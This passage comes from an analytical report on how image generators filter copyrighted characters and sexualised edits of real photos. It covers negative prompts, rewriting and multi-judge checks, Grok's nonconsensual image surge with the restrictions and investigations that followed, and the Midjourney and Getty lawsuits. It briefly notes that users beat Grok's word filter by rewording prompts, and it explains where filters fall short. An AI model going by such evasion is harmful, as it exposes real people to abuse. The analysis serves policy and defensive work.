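| Rewriting, with name and associated words as negative prompt | 4.3 | 0.81 |

Rewriting the prompt often failed because the new version kept the features that identified the character. In one example, GPT-4 removed Mario's name but described his face and clothes in detail. Rewritten prompts that still produced the character contained an average of 0.67 of the five caption words most associated with it, compared with 0.39 for those that did not.

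The formula may explain why negative prompts had so little effect on their own. If the prompt and the negative prompt are the same name, the two predictions are identical, and so is the combined prediction. The model still follows the name, but without the usual step of amplifying its effect. Once rewriting removes the name from the prompt, the predictions differ and the software can steer the image away from the character.

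The combination also worked on the other models the researchers tested. Three image models produced between 25 and 34 of the characters without any defence, and between 2 and 5 with both defences. The video model's count fell less, from 28 to 11.

These results depend on putting the right character's name in the negative prompt. That is easy when the user types the name, but the system has to infer it from a description. The researchers' prompt detectors caught most descriptions, but the test did not measure whether they identified the right character. Even with the correct name as the negative prompt, Playground produced about 10 characters from the 60-word descriptions, down from 21.

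### Telling the generator to be original

In *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*, Sarna, Li and von Gablenz (2025) of the reinsurer Munich Re tried adding instructions to these defences, using the same 50 characters. In the "step-by-step" instruction, they told the generator to imagine a new interpretation, add its own ideas and finally check that the picture was legally distinct from the original. In the "redesign" instruction, they asked for an original creation with different shapes, colours and clothing.

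People judged whether each picture infringed copyright. The table gives the percentage that they judged to infringe.

| Defence | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | PixArt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 78% | 66% |
| Redesign instruction only | 6% | 72% | 60% |
| Rewriting | 12% | 38% | 32% |
| Negative prompt | 12% | 16% | 44% |
| Rewriting and negative prompt | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Both, with step-by-step instruction | 0% | 2% | 6% |
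| Both, with redesign instruction | 0% | 4% | 4% |

Both studies tested PixArt and got similar results for rewriting with a negative prompt, 10% here and about 9% in He and colleagues' test. Their methods differed in some details, and one study used human judges while the other used GPT-4V, so the agreement makes both results more credible.

The evidence for the added instructions is weaker. On Stable Diffusion 3, the fall from 10% to 2% is a difference of only four characters, which could be chance. The researchers also chose the wording of the redesign instruction by comparing several versions on Stable Diffusion 2, and the instruction then worked best on that model.

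These generators also probably do not reason through the steps. They have no separate stage for checking whether the picture is legally distinct. Sarna and colleagues suspected that the redesign instruction sometimes worked better because it asked for different shapes, colours and clothing. Those words describe a different-looking figure, so they could help without any reasoning.

Negative prompts sometimes removed too much. For some characters, Stable Diffusion 3 produced only an empty background, which avoids infringement but is useless to the user. On Stable Diffusion 2, a negative prompt reduced the average relevance of the pictures by about 15%. The researchers measured relevance by comparing each picture with a list of the character's features, so part of that reduction may mean only that the picture no longer looked like the character.

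### Measuring resemblance

Other researchers have tried to identify the risky parts of a prompt or picture. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AMCR*, use a language model to split a prompt into parts such as the subject, clothing and colours. The software compares the CLIP embedding of each phrase with those of stored names and features of protected characters and logos. The language model then suggests replacements for the phrases with the highest similarity, and the software scores each replacement:

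score = λ · (reduction in risk) + (1 − λ) · (similarity to the original phrase)

A higher λ gives more weight to avoiding copyright problems, and a lower one to keeping the user's meaning.

Scoring phrases separately could be a weakness. In the Tootle example, "fox" and "trumpet" might each get a low risk score even though the whole prompt describes the character.

AMCR also compares parts of the generated picture with a protected reference image. It uses the generator's attention weights to find the regions most closely connected to the prompt, so that it can detect a small logo that would barely affect a score for the whole picture. The system's third part trains the generator further, penalising outputs that resemble the reference image.

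Yin and colleagues tested the image comparison on D-Rep, a collection of image pairs that people had scored for similarity. AMCR classified 73.5% of the pairs correctly, compared with 43.1% for the copy detector SSCD. The gap was smaller on images from LAION-5B, a larger dataset related to LAION-2B, where AMCR scored 59.3% and SSCD 57.3%. The paper gives examples of the prompt changes and further training but does not measure how often they prevent a character from appearing.

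Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CopyJudge*, designed a check on the finished image that imitates how courts compare works in copyright cases. It uses several copies of GPT-4o:

1. One copy breaks the generated picture and the protected picture into elements such as composition, colours and theme.
2. Another removes elements that copyright does not protect, such as generic ideas and common patterns.
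3. Three copies compare what remains and score the similarity from 0 to 1. They read each other's scores and reasons and may revise their own, for up to five rounds.
4. A final copy considers the discussion and gives the overall score. If it exceeds a threshold, the system flags the picture as infringing.

The researchers compared this method with conventional ones on D-Rep and on pictures of ten cartoon characters and ten artworks. The table shows the percentage that each method classified correctly.

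| Method | D-Rep | Cartoon characters | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 27.4% | 51.7% | 50.0% |
| SSCD | 43.7% | 58.3% | 90.0% |
| PDF-Emb, a copy detector trained on D-Rep | 79.9% | 61.7% | 81.7% |
| CopyJudge | 75.7% | 91.7% | 93.3% |

SSCD did nearly as well as CopyJudge on artworks, where the task was to recognise a particular picture. On characters, which can appear in new poses, it scored little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

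The character and artwork tests were small and probably easier than real use. Each contained 60 pictures, so CopyJudge's 91.7% means 55 correct answers. The researchers selected clear examples by hand and set each method's threshold to give its best result.

On D-Rep, AMCR and CopyJudge are barely more accurate than a detector that never flags anything. The published scores imply that only about 27% of the pairs counted as copies, so such a detector would be right about 73% of the time. The two methods do better on F1, which combines the share of copies caught with the share of flags that are correct. AMCR scored 0.57 and CopyJudge 0.51, while flagging every pair would score about 0.42.

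Liu, Shi and colleagues also used CopyJudge's explanations to rewrite prompts repeatedly until the similarity score fell. They tested this on DALL·E 3 with prompts that produced cartoon characters without naming them. The average score fell from 0.78 to 0.55, compared with 0.71 when they told the generator to leave the character out. But CopyJudge was used both to guide the rewriting and to grade the result, so a human judge might see less improvement.

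Both systems need a picture of the protected work, so a company would have to find the right picture in its collection before running either check.

### Generators in 2026

Current generators still produce copyrighted characters that the prompt does not name. Hoag and colleagues at Sony AI tested 14 image models in March 2026 with 1,809 prompts covering 201 characters, celebrities and logos. Every model produced recognisable examples. Of the three categories, the models on average refused logos least often and produced them most often, so the gap that Zhang and colleagues found with the Superman logo in 2023 remains.

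In October 2026, the startup VN.ai published a test of 15 popular image and video generators, which the Russian film site Фильм Про describes in *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*. All 15 produced a protected character at least once when the prompt did not name it. Midjourney v8.1 reproduced studios' characters more often than its competitors.

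VN.ai sells checks of this kind, so it benefits when the problem looks serious. "At least once" is also a strict standard, because a generator that produced an unnamed character in only 1% of attempts would have a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 300 attempts. Фильм Про does not report how many prompts VN.ai used or how often each generator failed on unnamed characters.

The article gives figures for what VN.ai calls brand safety, meaning whether characters appear in unsuitable scenes, such as violence or drug use. Midjourney broke VN.ai's standard on 37% of text prompts. MiniMax H3, a Chinese model, did so in 55% of cases when it made videos from an uploaded picture. These percentages do not show how often a description produced a character without naming it.

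Seedance 2.5, a video generator from the Chinese company ByteDance, was among the 15 but had improved markedly after Hollywood studios demanded changes. Users of the earlier Seedance 2.0 had shared videos of characters such as Spider-Man and Darth Vader. Disney and Paramount Skydance sent cease-and-desist letters to ByteDance, which promised to add safeguards, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI "clip art"* (2026). The European IP Helpdesk (2026) reported that the dispute had so far involved letters and public pressure but no notable lawsuits.

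The improvement suggests that ByteDance could have done more before the first release. But ByteDance also changed the model between versions, so new filters may not account for all of it. VN.ai's founder, Nelson Chu, argues that developers have little incentive to do more before release because famous characters attract paying users.

### Archetypes, parody and licensed use

Stricter protection can interfere with requests for ordinary subjects that resemble a character. Changing the picture is often better than refusing, because users who wanted the ordinary subject still get it. With Sarna and colleagues' defences, for example, Stable Diffusion 3 drew a generic snowman instead of Olaf from *Frozen* and a generic winged astronaut instead of Buzz Lightyear.

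Rewriting flagged prompts has a larger advantage over refusing them when few requests involve characters, because most flagged prompts are then false positives. If 1% of a million prompts described a protected character, the better of He and colleagues' two prompt detectors would wrongly flag about 33,000 of the others. Rewriting would probably give most of those users a usable picture, while refusal would give them none.

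Rewriting a prompt can still spoil an innocent request. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, the software replaces a plumber in brightly coloured clothes with a technician in neutral ones, to avoid producing Mario. A plumbing company whose staff wear bright colours would get an image showing the wrong uniform.

Developers also have to decide which characters to protect, and their lists may not match copyright law. *InGuard* protects Snow White but permits the manga hero Luffy because he is not one of its five listed characters. The Grimms' tale of Snow White is long out of copyright, although Disney's version of her is not. Similarly, the copyright on Mickey Mouse's original design has expired in the United States, but later designs may still be protected. A filter that blocks either character's name blocks all versions, including those out of copyright.

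People who are legally allowed to use a character lose the most from these defences. A company with a licence to put Mickey Mouse on a lunchbox has no use for a generic cartoon mouse, yet that mouse would count as a success under He and colleagues' consistency score. Neither the prompt nor the finished picture shows whether the user has a licence. A generator company could record licences in users' accounts and relax the filter for the characters those licences cover.

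Parody is harder to accommodate because it has no licence to record. A parody may deliberately put a children's character in a violent scene, which VN.ai's brand-safety test would count as a failure. Whether the picture is lawful can also depend on what the user does with it, but an output filter has to block or allow the picture before the user has done anything with it. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* quotes an objection to the studios' case against Midjourney that a picture from a machine does not show how the user will use it.

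## Grok's editing of photographs of real people

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which also runs inside Musk's social network, X. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users had Grok make sexualised versions of photographs of real people, including children, without asking the people in them.

404 Media had reported on such edits in May 2025, so xAI had more than half a year's warning. The surge began after X offered users a feature on 29 December for altering real photographs, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users could also send a photograph and a request to Grok's account on X, which publicly replied with the edited picture. Outsiders could collect these replies, which made the episode unusually easy to measure.

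### Counting the pictures

Three organisations published counts. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) covers nine days of Grok's posts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, estimated its total from a random sample of 20,000 pictures from 11 days, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes. AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, examined posts that mentioned Grok, and Computer Weekly reported its findings.

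| Who counted | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 4.4 million images posted in nine days | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | Sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images | 65%, or about 3 million, were sexualised images of women, men or children |
| AI Forensics | 50,000 posts from 25 December to 1 January | 53% contained people in "minimal attire" |

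The percentages differ partly because the newspaper's figure covers only women, while CCDH also counted men and children. The newspaper's figure is also deliberately conservative.

CCDH's sample was large, so the sampling error on its 65% figure is less than one percentage point. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less certain, because it implies only about 100 such pictures in the sample. With sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000. Labelling errors could matter more, since CCDH used AI to help classify the pictures and its category was "likely" children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 was CCDH's middle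 estimate rather than a minimum, and it counted images in a research category, not a legal one.

The New York Times and CCDH counted only pictures on X. Grok also has a separate website and app, where users can make pictures without posting them, so the total was probably higher.

### The restrictions and what they left open

X's first public response put the responsibility on users. It warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, according to *Ofcom investigates Elon Musk's X over Grok AI sexual deepfakes* (Cress and McMahon, 2026).

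On 9 January, X stopped the Grok account from posting generated pictures for anyone but paying subscribers. Everyone could still use X's editing button and the separate Grok website and app.

On 14 January, Musk said that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal and that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes cause something unexpected, which the company would fix. By the next morning, X had announced measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the change reportedly covered the Grok account's public posts but not the Grok assistant, a private chat window inside X. The change also relied on geoblocking, so it applied only to users in certain countries. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that X limited its promise to places where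 such edits are illegal.

On the morning of 15 January, people in the UK, France and Belgium could reportedly still make these edits. The Media Leader reported that The Verge had found them easy to make, and Engadget reported that the separate app still allowed them. On 26 January, CBS News reported that verified X users and users of the app and website could still make them.

By 19 March, xAI had restricted image generation on the website and app to subscribers. A paywall means fewer people can make forbidden pictures and makes those who do easier to trace, but it doesn't filter what subscribers generate. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform. Hosting such material is a separate failure from generating it, and pictures online in June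 may predate the restrictions.

### A permissive rule, a weak filter or uneven coverage

These events could have three causes. The company's rules may have allowed the edits. The rules may have forbidden the edits, but a filter may have failed to recognise them. Alternatively, a working restriction may have covered one way of reaching Grok but not another.

A permissive rule most likely explains the volume. If a filter had been catching 90% of sexualising requests, users would have had to make 30 million requests in 11 days for CCDH's 3 million pictures to get through, and Grok would have refused about 1,700 a minute. That is hard to believe, because Grok produced only about 1.6 million other pictures on X in the same period. X's promise of 14 January also suggests a permissive rule, because the company announced the restriction as a new measure and limited it to certain countries. Elsewhere,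 the rule apparently still allowed the edits.

Vergnolle argues that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built", for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The evidence for this motive is indirect, but the staffing figures are consistent with it. Internal documents reportedly put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, when the service was growing to an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year.

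The Media Leader reports that Grok already blocked one kind of explicit picture and that users avoided the block by changing their wording. Every word-based filter since Midjourney's has had the same weakness. Musk's explanation fits those cases but not most of the pictures, which people made using a feature that X had offered them.

The pictures of children, about 0.5% of CCDH's sample, are harder to classify. Musk said that Grok refuses illegal requests, so a filter should have stopped any that were illegal, but outsiders can't tell whether a filter passed them or none was running.

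Uneven coverage is the best-documented problem, because reporters could test it directly. Vergnolle found that xAI offers Grok in three variants, and the January restrictions did not apply to all of them. If the variants share a generator, a filter on the generator would have covered them all, whereas a restriction on the Grok account covers only that account. These differences in coverage probably explain much of what reporters found after 14 January, although edits by verified users suggest that coverage was incomplete on X too.

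The gaps were harder to interpret because X tied its rule to local law. According to Ofcom (2026), the regulator for online safety, sharing an intimate image without consent was already illegal in Britain in January, but creating or requesting one became illegal only on 6 February. If someone in Britain made such a picture in a private chat on 15 January, the geoblock may have failed, or X may have been applying its rule literally.

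### Why a filter has to judge the text and the picture together

An ordinary prompt contains the whole request. An edit has two inputs, an instruction and an uploaded picture, and each may be harmless without the other. Forgery provides a simple example. "Add a signature" is a normal request for a birthday card but not for somebody else's contract. Suppose users send 1,000 edits, 250 of each kind:

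| Instruction | Birthday card | Somebody else's contract |
|---|---|---|
| "Add a signature" | Permitted | Forbidden |
| "Brighten the picture" | Permitted | Permitted |

A text filter that refuses every request for a signature stops the 250 forgeries but also blocks 250 requests to sign birthday cards. A picture filter that refuses every contract also stops the forgeries, but it blocks 250 people who only wanted a clearer scan. Half of each filter's refusals are mistakes, and changing the threshold doesn't help, because each filter checks only one input and identifying a forgery takes both.

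Refusing only when both filters flag the request would solve this example, but it fails when the instruction is unclear without the picture, as with "Finish this." A better filter considers both inputs together and predicts what the edit would produce. A vision-language model can do this, and OpenAI's current system already checks both inputs.

The output filter needs the original picture too. Suppose a classifier scores how much a picture exposes a person, from 0 to 1:

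| Edit | Original | Result | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour correction of a beach photograph | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sexualising edit of a portrait | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A filter that checks only the results can't distinguish these edits. It allows both at a threshold of 0.6 and blocks both at 0.4. A filter that measures how much each edit raises the score can block the second and allow the first. It also needs a fixed limit on the result's score, or it would allow an illegal picture that someone uploaded and barely changed.

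The European Union's new ban on such edits uses a similar comparison. According to the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the ban exempts changes to pictures of adults that do not increase the exposure of intimate parts or alter the nature of sexual activity. A company that checks only the finished picture could not apply that exemption.

Consent is a harder problem, because neither input shows it. A person may edit their own photograph in a way that would be abusive if a stranger did it. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a campaign group, wants generators to ask for confirmation of consent whenever they depict a real person. Users could lie, but the question would rule out the excuse of ignorance. X could also have checked whether the account requesting an edit was the one that had posted the photograph, which a stand-alone generator cannot do. Someone could evade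 this check by downloading the photograph and uploading it again, but the extra step would have made casual abuse less convenient.

The bluntest solution is to refuse uploads that show realistic faces, as OpenAI did during DALL·E 2's preview. This prevents most abuse of this kind, but it also blocks harmless edits, such as removing a stranger from the background of a holiday photograph.

### Investigations after a year

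Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. When X announced its restrictions, Ofcom welcomed them, describing them as covering "the Grok account", but kept the investigation open.

The investigation covers X but not the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok service. Britain's Online Safety Act regulates search engines, services that publish pornography and services where users share content with each other. A chatbot service may fall outside the relevant duties when a user creates an illegal picture in a private conversation with it. The law therefore had much the same gap as X's restrictions.

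Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says that in October the regulator narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had found that some accounts without age verification could reach pornography on X under certain conditions. X corrected this problem, which had little to do with Grok. Ofcom has not issued a provisional finding against X and has promised another update before the end of the year. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

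The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. It had not reached a decision by early December. Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and that in one it had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The duty to assess risks has little effect on an image generator's filters if the platform can leave the generator out of its report.

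Britain's data protection regulator opened an investigation into X and xAI on 3 February, partly to determine whether they had built in adequate safeguards. Canada's Privacy Commissioner has finished its investigation and found in June that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January. All three restored access within about three weeks, Malaysia and the Philippines after the company promised or added safeguards.

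### What the new laws require of filters

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit pictures of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

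A company can break the law without intending its product for this use if such pictures are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" them. The company must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report. Under that standard, Grok's failures in the weeks after 14 January would be harder to excuse than the first ones, because reporters had published them. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards, but the law sets no maximum error rate.

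The ban applies to intimate parts and explicit activity, so it may exclude many of the pictures of people in "minimal attire" that the researchers counted in January. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

The ban applies when a system can produce the pictures "without requiring significant technical modification", and anyone who runs Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, can leave out its checker. If regulators decide that this is not a significant modification, developers will have to change the model itself rather than rely on a separate filter. During the drafting, AlgorithmWatch warned lawmakers not to endanger open-source development through overregulation.

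Britain has made it an offence to make or supply tools for creating fake intimate images, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance. In September, Ofcom warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of such images.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another law when it had not yet enforced the Digital Services Act against X. The criticism is fair for X, but that act regulates platforms, while the new ban also covers generators with no social network attached, including Grok's separate app. Enforcement of the ban has barely begun. The Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing about "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular such websites were still accessible in the EU,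 according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

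## Two lawsuits about prompt filters

The EU's ban on fake intimate pictures requires companies to have adequate safeguards. American and British copyright law has no such rule for image generators, so courts have to decide what a filter, or the lack of one, proves. In Los Angeles, film studios are suing Midjourney partly because it had no filter for their characters. In London, Getty Images dropped one claim against Stability AI after Stability blocked certain prompts, but it continued to argue that the model itself was an infringing copy.

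### The filters that Midjourney already had

Disney, Universal and several of their subsidiaries sued Midjourney in federal court on 11 June 2025. Their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) describes the service as a "virtual vending machine" for unauthorised copies. No court has yet decided whether Midjourney infringed the studios' copyrights, as the complaint alleges.

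The studios' argument about filters has four steps:

1. Midjourney already refuses some requests automatically, including requests for nudity and violence.
2. Other AI services use filters to limit copyright infringement.
3. Midjourney could therefore protect the studios' characters by rejecting prompts that ask for them and by screening finished pictures.
4. The studios asked Midjourney to do this, and it chose not to.

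Midjourney (2025) concedes much of the factual basis in its formal answer. It admits that it uses technical measures against nudity and some violent content, and that it has taken none specific to the studios' works. It denies that it has to take any, and says it does not know enough about other services to comment on their filters. In their passages on filters, the studios do not name those services or say how well their filters work.

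The studios vary in how much they claim a filter could do. Early in the complaint they write that Midjourney "could easily stop" the infringement, and later that it could stop "or at least minimize" it. The later claim is much easier to defend, because Midjourney could not simply reuse its nudity filter to block cartoon characters. It would need a list of characters and probably a new output filter.

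A filter that blocked a list of names would have stopped most of the studios' own examples. Of the first 29 in the complaint's main list, 28 came from prompts that named a character, film, series or studio. The exception was a general request for fighting superheroes, which produced Spider-Man. The complaint also includes eight examples collected by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen, whose prompts named none of the characters. One of those prompts was a single ordinary word, and it produced Spider-Man, Loki and Elsa. An input filter could hardly block that word without refusing many innocent requests, so Midjourney would need to check the generated pictures. These examples show that such failures happen but not how often, because the studios and researchers selected them.

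Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle to filtering. According to figures that the studios attribute to Midjourney, each picture takes about a minute of graphics-processor time. A prompt classifier such as Latent Guard takes only milliseconds, and even an output filter that took a full second would add less than 2%. Deciding which pictures to forbid is harder, but Midjourney had already banned the word "Afghan". If researchers are right that it did so because of a copyright problem, it was once willing to use a blocklist to deal with copyright.

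### How a missing filter becomes evidence of wilfulness

Under American law, a copyright owner can ask for a sum per infringed work instead of proving a financial loss. The usual maximum is $30,000 per work, but it rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, meaning the infringer knew about it or recklessly ignored the risk. The court counts works rather than pictures, so a million pictures of characters from one film would not multiply the sum by a million.

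The studios cite the filters to argue that Midjourney's infringement was a choice. They say that they wrote to the company identifying the characters its service was producing, that it could have used its existing filters to respond, and that it instead released a new version, V7, on 3 April 2025.

The letters are stronger evidence for Disney than for Universal. Midjourney says it received Disney's letter on 11 December 2024, six months before the lawsuit, and Universal's only just before the lawsuit. It admits that it answered neither, though the studios say it told Disney's lawyers in December that it was reviewing their letter. If Midjourney's dates are right, it released V7 after Disney had warned it but before Universal had.

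Failing to add a filter does not prove wilfulness on its own. A company that reasonably believes its service is lawful has a reason not to filter, and Midjourney says it believes this. The studios therefore need the letters as evidence too. Without a warning, Midjourney could more easily say that it had never considered the problem, although its public gallery would make that hard to believe. The gallery, called Explore, lets visitors search users' generated pictures by name, and the complaint reproduces pages of results for characters such as Yoda and Shrek.

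### Who is responsible for what users request

The studios mainly claim that Midjourney itself copies their characters. They also claim, on two grounds, that Midjourney is responsible for its users' infringement if the court decides that users do the copying.

| Claim | What the studios have to show | How they use the filters |
|---|---|---|
| Direct infringement | Midjourney itself copied, displayed or distributed their works | To show that the infringement was wilful |
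| Vicarious infringement | Midjourney could control its users' infringement and profited directly from it | To show that it can control what users generate |
| Contributory infringement | Midjourney knowingly encouraged or contributed to its users' infringement | To show that it refused to take simple precautions |

The filters are most useful to the studios on the vicarious claim, which does not require proof that Midjourney knew about any particular infringement. Midjourney admits that it has the right and ability to moderate prompts, and that its terms let it remove users who repeatedly infringe copyright. To show that Midjourney profits from infringement, the studios point to subscriptions costing $10 to $120 a month and to revenue of about $300 million in 2024. Midjourney denies that people subscribe in order to infringe.

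The legal test concerns what a company is able to do, and every request to Midjourney passes through its own servers. Under this argument, having filters would not in itself count against Midjourney, although a company that blocked nothing would leave less evidence of control. The argument would be weaker against the developer of an open-weight model, who cannot stop a stranger from running a downloaded copy.

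Contributory infringement is harder for the studios to prove. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), a case about file-sharing software, the US Supreme Court treated the lack of a filter as one sign that the company wanted its users to infringe. It also said that if a product had substantial lawful uses, failing to prevent infringement would not make the company liable without other evidence of intent. In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), the court went further and held that an internet provider was not liable merely because it continued to serve customers it knew were infringing. The provider had to intend its service to be used for infringement, as shown by either encouraging infringement or offering a service tailored to it.

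Midjourney relied on *Cox* in July 2026, when it asked the judge to reject the contributory claim without a trial. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that the motion was still pending in the autumn. *Cox* makes the missing filter less useful to the studios on this claim, because declining to add a precaution is not the same as encouraging infringement. The studios have other evidence, including the Explore page, which they say advertises the service's ability to produce their characters and shows visitors the prompts behind the pictures. Even if Midjourney wins the motion, the direct and vicarious claims will remain.

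### Midjourney's defence

Midjourney says that its models learn general patterns from billions of pictures, much as a person learns to draw, and that each new picture is "synthesized from scratch". This is a fair description of how a diffusion model usually works, but it does not address the claim about characters. An illustrator who draws Darth Vader from memory also starts with a blank page, and the drawing may still infringe. The description also does not rule out memorisation of particular pictures, which other researchers have demonstrated in Stable Diffusion.

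The company also argues that training is fair use, an exception in American law that permits some copying without permission. It cites two rulings from June 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which judges called the training of language models highly transformative. The rulings help Midjourney less on whether its outputs infringe copyright. Anthropic had placed software between its model and its users to stop infringing text from reaching them, and the authors who sued did not claim that any such text had got through. The judge said that their case would have been different if it had. In *Kadrey*, Meta's model would not reproduce more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. Midjourney has no comparable protection for the studios' characters, and the studios' complaint includes pages of pictures of them.

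Midjourney argues more convincingly that it cannot tell from a picture alone whether the picture infringes copyright. Users may be making fan art, satire or private sketches. Some may have the studios' permission, since Midjourney says dozens of its subscribers use the studios' corporate email addresses.

Midjourney's alternative is to act on notices from copyright owners. According to Bloomberg Government's summary, the company says it cannot actively police its tens of millions of users. In its written answer, Midjourney makes the narrower claim that it cannot know a picture infringes unless the owner reports it and explains how somebody is using it. It says the studios should have identified individual pictures and where they appeared on its site, which would also have given the users a chance to respond.

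Notices are a reasonable way to deal with a disputed picture, because a person can consider the context, but they are a poor way to prevent copies. The owner has to find each picture first, which is impossible if the user has kept it private, and removing one does not stop the model from producing another. A law that protects websites from liability for what their users upload may also be a poor fit for material that the website's own model produced. Midjourney claims that protection, but the studios argue that Midjourney makes the copies itself.

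The studios want the court to forbid Midjourney from offering its image and video services without "appropriate copyright protection measures", but they do not define "appropriate". No filter catches everything, so a judge who granted the order would have to decide how many missed characters are acceptable and how many parodies Midjourney may wrongly refuse. Requiring Midjourney to block listed names would be easy to check but would miss unnamed characters. Requiring it to prevent every recognisable character would cover those, but Midjourney might have to shut down the service to comply.

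### Warner Bros. and the training data

Warner Bros. filed a similar lawsuit in September 2025. The company alleges that Midjourney trained its system on "illegal copies" of the studio's works and encourages subscribers to make pictures and videos of characters such as Batman, Scooby-Doo and the Powerpuff Girls, according to AP News' *Warner Bros. sues Midjourney for AI-generated images of Superman, Bugs Bunny* (2025). The court has since combined the lawsuit with the Disney and Universal case.

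Much of the litigation in 2026 has concerned access to Midjourney's training data. In November 2025 the company chose to answer some of the studios' written questions by handing over records, which American procedure allows when the other side can find the answers there just as easily. The parties still had to settle what Midjourney would hand over and how. The court issued an order on this in August 2026, and on 29 September Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved the parties' detailed agreement.

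Under that arrangement, PayAuthors reports, Midjourney must:

- identify every place where it stores the pictures and videos that it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model and its video model;
- copy all of this material, with captions and any embeddings it has kept, to online storage that the studios' lawyers and experts control;
- provide a named person who will declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing, and whom the studios' lawyers can question.

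The two sides will share the cost. The September order gives the studios a way to look for evidence. It is not a finding that Midjourney trained on their films unlawfully.

The data could affect the arguments about both filters and training. Experts can use the captions to count how many pictures Midjourney had labelled "Yoda" or "Elsa". A large number would suggest that the company could have removed many of them by searching for the names, which would support the studios' claim that it controlled what the model learned. The pictures may also show whether a suspicious output closely matches a particular film frame or is a new drawing of the character. Outsiders have never been able to make these checks on Midjourney, and they may not see the results this time because the material goes only to the studios' lawyers and experts.

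### The blocked prompts in the Getty case

Getty Images licenses photographs to newspapers, advertisers and other businesses. It sued Stability AI in London, alleging that the company had copied millions of its pictures to train Stable Diffusion and that the model's outputs reproduced some of them. The trial took place in June 2025, and Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave judgment on 4 November.

By then, Getty had abandoned much of its case. It dropped the claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the United Kingdom. It also dropped the claim about outputs. The High Court's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) explains that Stability had blocked the prompts that Getty said had produced the infringing examples, and that this "substantially achieved" what Getty could have won on that claim.

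So the filter helped to end the dispute over outputs, but it was not the only reason. When the parties returned to court in December, the judge quoted a letter in which Getty said that its decision to abandon the claims reflected "the impact of oral evidence". The trial had evidently gone badly enough for Getty to reconsider. In the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the judge decided to dismiss the abandoned claims and have the order state how Getty had come to abandon them, so that nobody could later suggest that the court had ruled on them. The case is therefore no authority for the idea that a company can avoid liability by blocking prompts.

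Bristows' *The judgment in Getty Images v Stability AI* describes the block as filters on the specific prompts, but a model that reproduces a photograph from one prompt may do so from another. Stability could block prompts only on services it ran, not on downloaded copies of the model. Getty could accept the block as a practical end to this part of the lawsuit, but the block did not show that the model could no longer produce the pictures.

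Getty continued with a trade mark claim that also concerned outputs. Some generated pictures carried imitations of its watermarks, the faint logos that Getty puts on unpaid previews. The judge found a limited amount of infringement and later refused Stability permission to appeal. According to Keeling's *Getty Image Loses Copyright Infringement Claim Against Stability AI*, the judge held Stability responsible for the marks, rather than the users who typed the prompts. Trade mark law differs from copyright law, and an English ruling does not bind a court in California. But the finding shows that a company may not be able to blame the user's prompt when its model adds something the user never requested.

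### Whether the weights are an infringing copy

The most important copyright claim left in the case concerned the model's weights. British law restricts the import and commercial distribution of an "infringing copy", and treats an imported article as one if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued as follows:

1. The weights are an article, even though they are not a physical object.
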